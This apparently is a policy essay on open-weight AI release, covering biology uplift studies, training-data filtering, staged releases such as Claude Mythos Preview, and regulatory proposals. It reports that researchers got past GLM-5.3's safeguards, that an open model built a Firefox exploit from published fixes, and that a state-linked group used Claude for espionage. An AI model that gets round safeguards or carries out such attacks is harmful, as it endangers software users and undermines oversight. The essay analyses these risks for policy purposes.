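If the best models of 2025 gave beginners so little practical help, publishing equally capable weights would have added little to this risk. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a more worrying result from a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group using only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because beginners often get the physical work wrong even with a good plan. Neither study covers trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

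### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If refusals are easy to train away, a developer can try leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data. They then attacked the filtered models by training them further on such text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times better than earlier methods that add safeguards after the main training. The paper found no loss in unrelated abilities.

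The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. The study tested small models, with less than a hundredth of GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge by itself, but the study didn't test this.

Moonshot has since tried filtering the training data of a very large model, targeting hacking instead of biology. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, though it still beat its predecessor.

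This filtering was a weaker version of the *Deep Ignorance* approach. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training, so the filtering probably affected only the later stage of training. Hacking is also harder to filter out than biology, because finding a security flaw is similar to ordinary debugging.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a staged release

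In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and initially gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure important software. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as the first able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level and meant the delay to give defenders a head start. The selected organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

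The restricted stage lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could still have reversed either step.

By September, Fasano and colleagues considered the head start over, because GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and anyone could download it. The head start would then have lasted four to five months. Barry's estimate suggests they may have declared it over slightly early, because a model six to seven months behind in August would match the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

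Defenders' gains in that time are harder to establish, because finding a vulnerability does not by itself protect users. Mozilla, for example, publishes fixes for its Firefox browser in its public code before they reach users, and attackers can read a fix to work out what was broken. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information available when each Firefox version came out.

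It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The resulting web page would have taken a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. In the most recent versions, the published fix was not enough for the attack, and the model combined it with a flaw that nobody had yet made public. Mozilla patched that flaw after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

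The experiment exposes a problem for staged release. Each flaw that vetted defenders fix in public gives hints to anyone with a capable open-weight model. The defenders' head start helps most when updates reach users quickly, and Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week.

Chinese developers also stage their releases, but over much shorter periods. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro about eleven days after offering each model as a service. That was long enough for two governments to test K3, but far too short for the world's software companies to act on the findings. The two-week delay seems to have done little for GLM-5.3's safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues got past them easily.

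### What closed release does not prevent

Keeping the weights private does not stop people from misusing a model through its API. By December 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, though these weaknesses were getting harder to exploit. For some kinds of harmful request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier.

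Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. It noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run downloaded weights instead, Anthropic might never have found out.

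Private weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. The secret theft of a leading model could be worse than its open release. The thief would get abilities like those AISI measured with the safeguards off, while defenders would have no copy and might not know to prepare.

Finally, a competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights by training its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when K3 came out, which left little time to do this. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did well on general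 tests but poorly on hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and would have left K3 few such answers to learn from. If that is right, the filters on a closed model also limit what an open-weight competitor can learn from it.

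## The objections of open-source advocates, and the replies

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp. In *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es, he writes that the two sides disagree less about whether open weights can create risk than about when the risk justifies restricting a release. They also disagree about whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly concentrate power in the largest AI companies.

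### Risk compared with what people can already do

A model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds little danger, however many people download it. Advocates therefore want regulators to look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. The 25 authors include people from Hugging Face, Mozilla AI, GitHub, the Open Source Initiative and Meta. They tried the method on two kinds of misuse:

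| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out | Lone hackers, small groups or states | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
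| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Users adapt models to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use them; victims have already suffered harm |
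| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | AI also helps defenders | Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, but action against specially adapted ones is |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance with attackers does not shift much | People will go on misusing existing models, whatever safeguards later ones have |

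"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making non-consensual sexual images. It also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make them wrong.

The low rating for software flaws depends heavily on the assumptions in the last row, which look much weaker now that Ament and colleagues have attacked Firefox with an open-weight model. They were researchers, not criminals, but the same rating method would probably give a higher rating today.

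The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small steps add up. A rule that allows every modest increase over the best model already available for download puts no limit on the total increase. On the ExploitBench hacking test, for example, Kimi K3 scored only eight points higher than GLM-5.2, so someone who compared just those two might have approved K3. K3 would then have become the baseline for the next model.

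This problem comes from the choice of baseline more than from the framework. Steps 2 and 3 use a world without open models as the baseline, but the framework also allows others, such as releasing the same model through an API. For a developer deciding about one model, existing downloads are a reasonable baseline, because the developer can't undo them. A regulator setting a rule for many releases also needs a fixed baseline, or it will never count the accumulated risk. The Code uses a moving baseline when it exempts models weaker than a downloadable one from security duties.

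Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle release decisions on its own. It doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

### Outside scrutiny and equal tools for defenders

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the campaign. The first signatories included Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Mistral, Meta and Microsoft. The signatories on Microsoft's later copy also include Google, OpenAI, Amazon, the research group EleutherAI and the European software company SAP. Buytaert puts the total at more than 230. The letter is about American policy, but most of its reasoning would apply to the EU too.

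The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that openness may still make AI safer overall. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model and find weaknesses its developer missed. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

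The case for scrutiny is strong as far as research goes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several kinds of safety research need the weights, and that closed developers make experiments hard to repeat by regularly retiring models. (They add that other research needs the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private.)

The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. A fix to open-source software protects users once they install it, but people who misuse a model have no reason to install a safer version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* likewise contrasts open-weight models with traditional open-source software, which community review generally makes more secure.

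Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July in a post the company published. He agreed with much of it, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever having advocated a ban. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

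The asymmetry is plausible, because a vaccine has to reach millions of people and a software update only has to reach their computers. It is less clear whether models can help attackers that much. The laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit on the core tasks, but it did not include experts or later models. Tests of a model can show what it enables an attacker to do, but not how fast hospitals, software companies and governments would respond, which also affects the outcome.

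The Firefox experiments support both sides of the debate about hacking, because the model found an unpublished flaw that could have gone to a criminal as easily as to Mozilla.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to run their own models, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent them computers to do so. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, since he openly supports tighter chip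 controls and action against distillation, which would both hold back Chinese developers. OpenAI signed the letter after first abstaining, so a company's business model does not fully predict its position.

### Duties that assume the developer is in control

The most specific objection to the EU's approach is that the duties to monitor, restrict and recall a model require continuing control, which an open developer has given up. The principle in Buytaert's title, that responsibility follows control, would shift duties towards whoever runs the model.

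In 2023, before the Act was final, Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub, Open Future and others jointly asked EU lawmakers for proportionate requirements that took open development into account. They got part of what they wanted. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls the Act's open-source exemption a notable exception among legal frameworks, many of which don't yet distinguish open-weight from proprietary models. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, but for these the final Code relaxes some duties once the weights are public, while keeping the duty to monitor.

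Another possibility is to regulate the companies between developers and users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to recognise that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Kapoor and colleagues likewise note that hosting firms know which models their customers use and could help developers monitor them. Regulating these companies would not reach anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

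The usual reply is that the duties apply only to the most capable models, so a university or start-up that publishes a small model is exempt. This is true for now, but if the Commission leaves the compute threshold unchanged, the duties will gradually extend to developers well behind the leaders.

A stronger reply is that an open developer has full control until it publishes the model. Because it chose a form of release that makes later correction impossible, it is reasonable to expect more of it beforehand. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes this position, arguing that banning open models is a terrible idea but that their developers should not therefore be exempt from reducing risks.

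Some critics think the EU rules require too little of open developers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies significant gaps in how the Act and the Code deal with open-weight models. Open-source advocates consider the same duties an unfair burden. Both complaints arise because the rules were written for a continuing service and fit a one-time publication badly. Requiring more of open developers before release and less afterwards would resolve much of both complaints.

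### Dependence on a few foreign firms

Advocates also argue that restrictions would give a few companies control of a technology that everyone needs. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, while people who download an open model can change it. Schiffer, in an August 2026 article for Just Security, adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones.

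Closed release poses a practical danger for European companies, which can lose access to the models they build on. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A European company that had built a product on either model could do nothing about it. The ability to withdraw a model makes closed release safer, but it can also be used for reasons unrelated to European users.

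Critics reply that downloadable models don't free Europe from foreign suppliers either. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The Centre for Future Generations warns that using them uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

Buytaert would answer that sovereignty depends on who controls software, not on where it comes from. He is right about the copy a company already has, which keeps working whatever happens in Beijing or Washington. But models go out of date within months, and the company still depends on a foreign developer for the next one. It may also inherit security weaknesses. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer for the Manhattan Institute, cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to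 jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Open weights therefore protect Europe much better against a sudden cut-off than against falling behind. Only capable European models would protect against both, and Kapoor and colleagues caution that open models are unlikely to make the market for chips less concentrated.

### What the proposals could do about published weights

None of the proposals made in 2026 could affect private copies, but they would have different effects on hosted copies, future releases and the alternatives that people can use.

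US officials considered several versions of a ban on Chinese open-weight models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They discussed adding to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, issuing an official warning against the models, and allowing US companies to host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans. Officials revived the idea in July 2026 after Kimi K3 came out, and The Decoder reports that senior officials also discussed forbidding US cloud companies to do business with the models' developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had taken no Entity List action over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese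 Open-Weight Models* (2026).

A ban would remove Chinese models from American hosts and law-abiding businesses. Amodei objects that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and attackers could keep using private copies or foreign hosts. Making hosts liable looks more useful than a full ban, because it would give them a reason to filter requests and check customers, which they may not do now.

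**The same tests for open and closed models**

Amodei wants mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before developers release any sufficiently capable model. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory tests as any others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release a model, and rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

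Testing cannot change weights that are already public, though defenders can learn from it what to prepare for. It could prevent the next dangerous release, but only if the developer's government takes part, and Amodei accepts that effective testing would need China's agreement. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this proposal. It requires providers to evaluate both open and closed models, but they don't need official approval before release.

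The US has done the opposite. Its government's review before release is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The review therefore leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release. Xinhua adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump, but by then people may already have the weights.

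The leading AI companies want to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose offering them a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. To qualify, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect open developers against claims over misuse.

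This would leave existing Chinese weights in place and try to draw users away from them. Hedlin has a similar aim but would have the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models met set standards of performance and safety. Ordinary businesses might well switch, but an attacker would still choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards. These plans would therefore do more to reduce dependence on Chinese models than to prevent misuse.

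**Export controls.** A government can try to control the weights or the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. According to another article on Just Security, extending such controls to open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. American courts might also treat weights as protected speech; Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled.

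Controls on chips avoid these problems. In November 2026 the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), which should make it harder for Chinese developers to train models abroad. That could slow the development of later models, but anyone with enough hardware can still run those already published.

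### How China weighs openness against control

The Chinese government's choices matter more for open weights than any of these American plans, because it could stop most of the strongest releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies users, attention and talent, and releasing weights suits developers that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

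In a speech in July, China's leader Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a tension the government has not resolved. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the largest models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger.

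In October, Beijing announced draft export controls. The Center for a New American Security, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats them as a possible move away from Beijing's long support for open models. If the final rules cover the most capable weights, European companies could keep the Chinese models they have downloaded but might not get newer ones.
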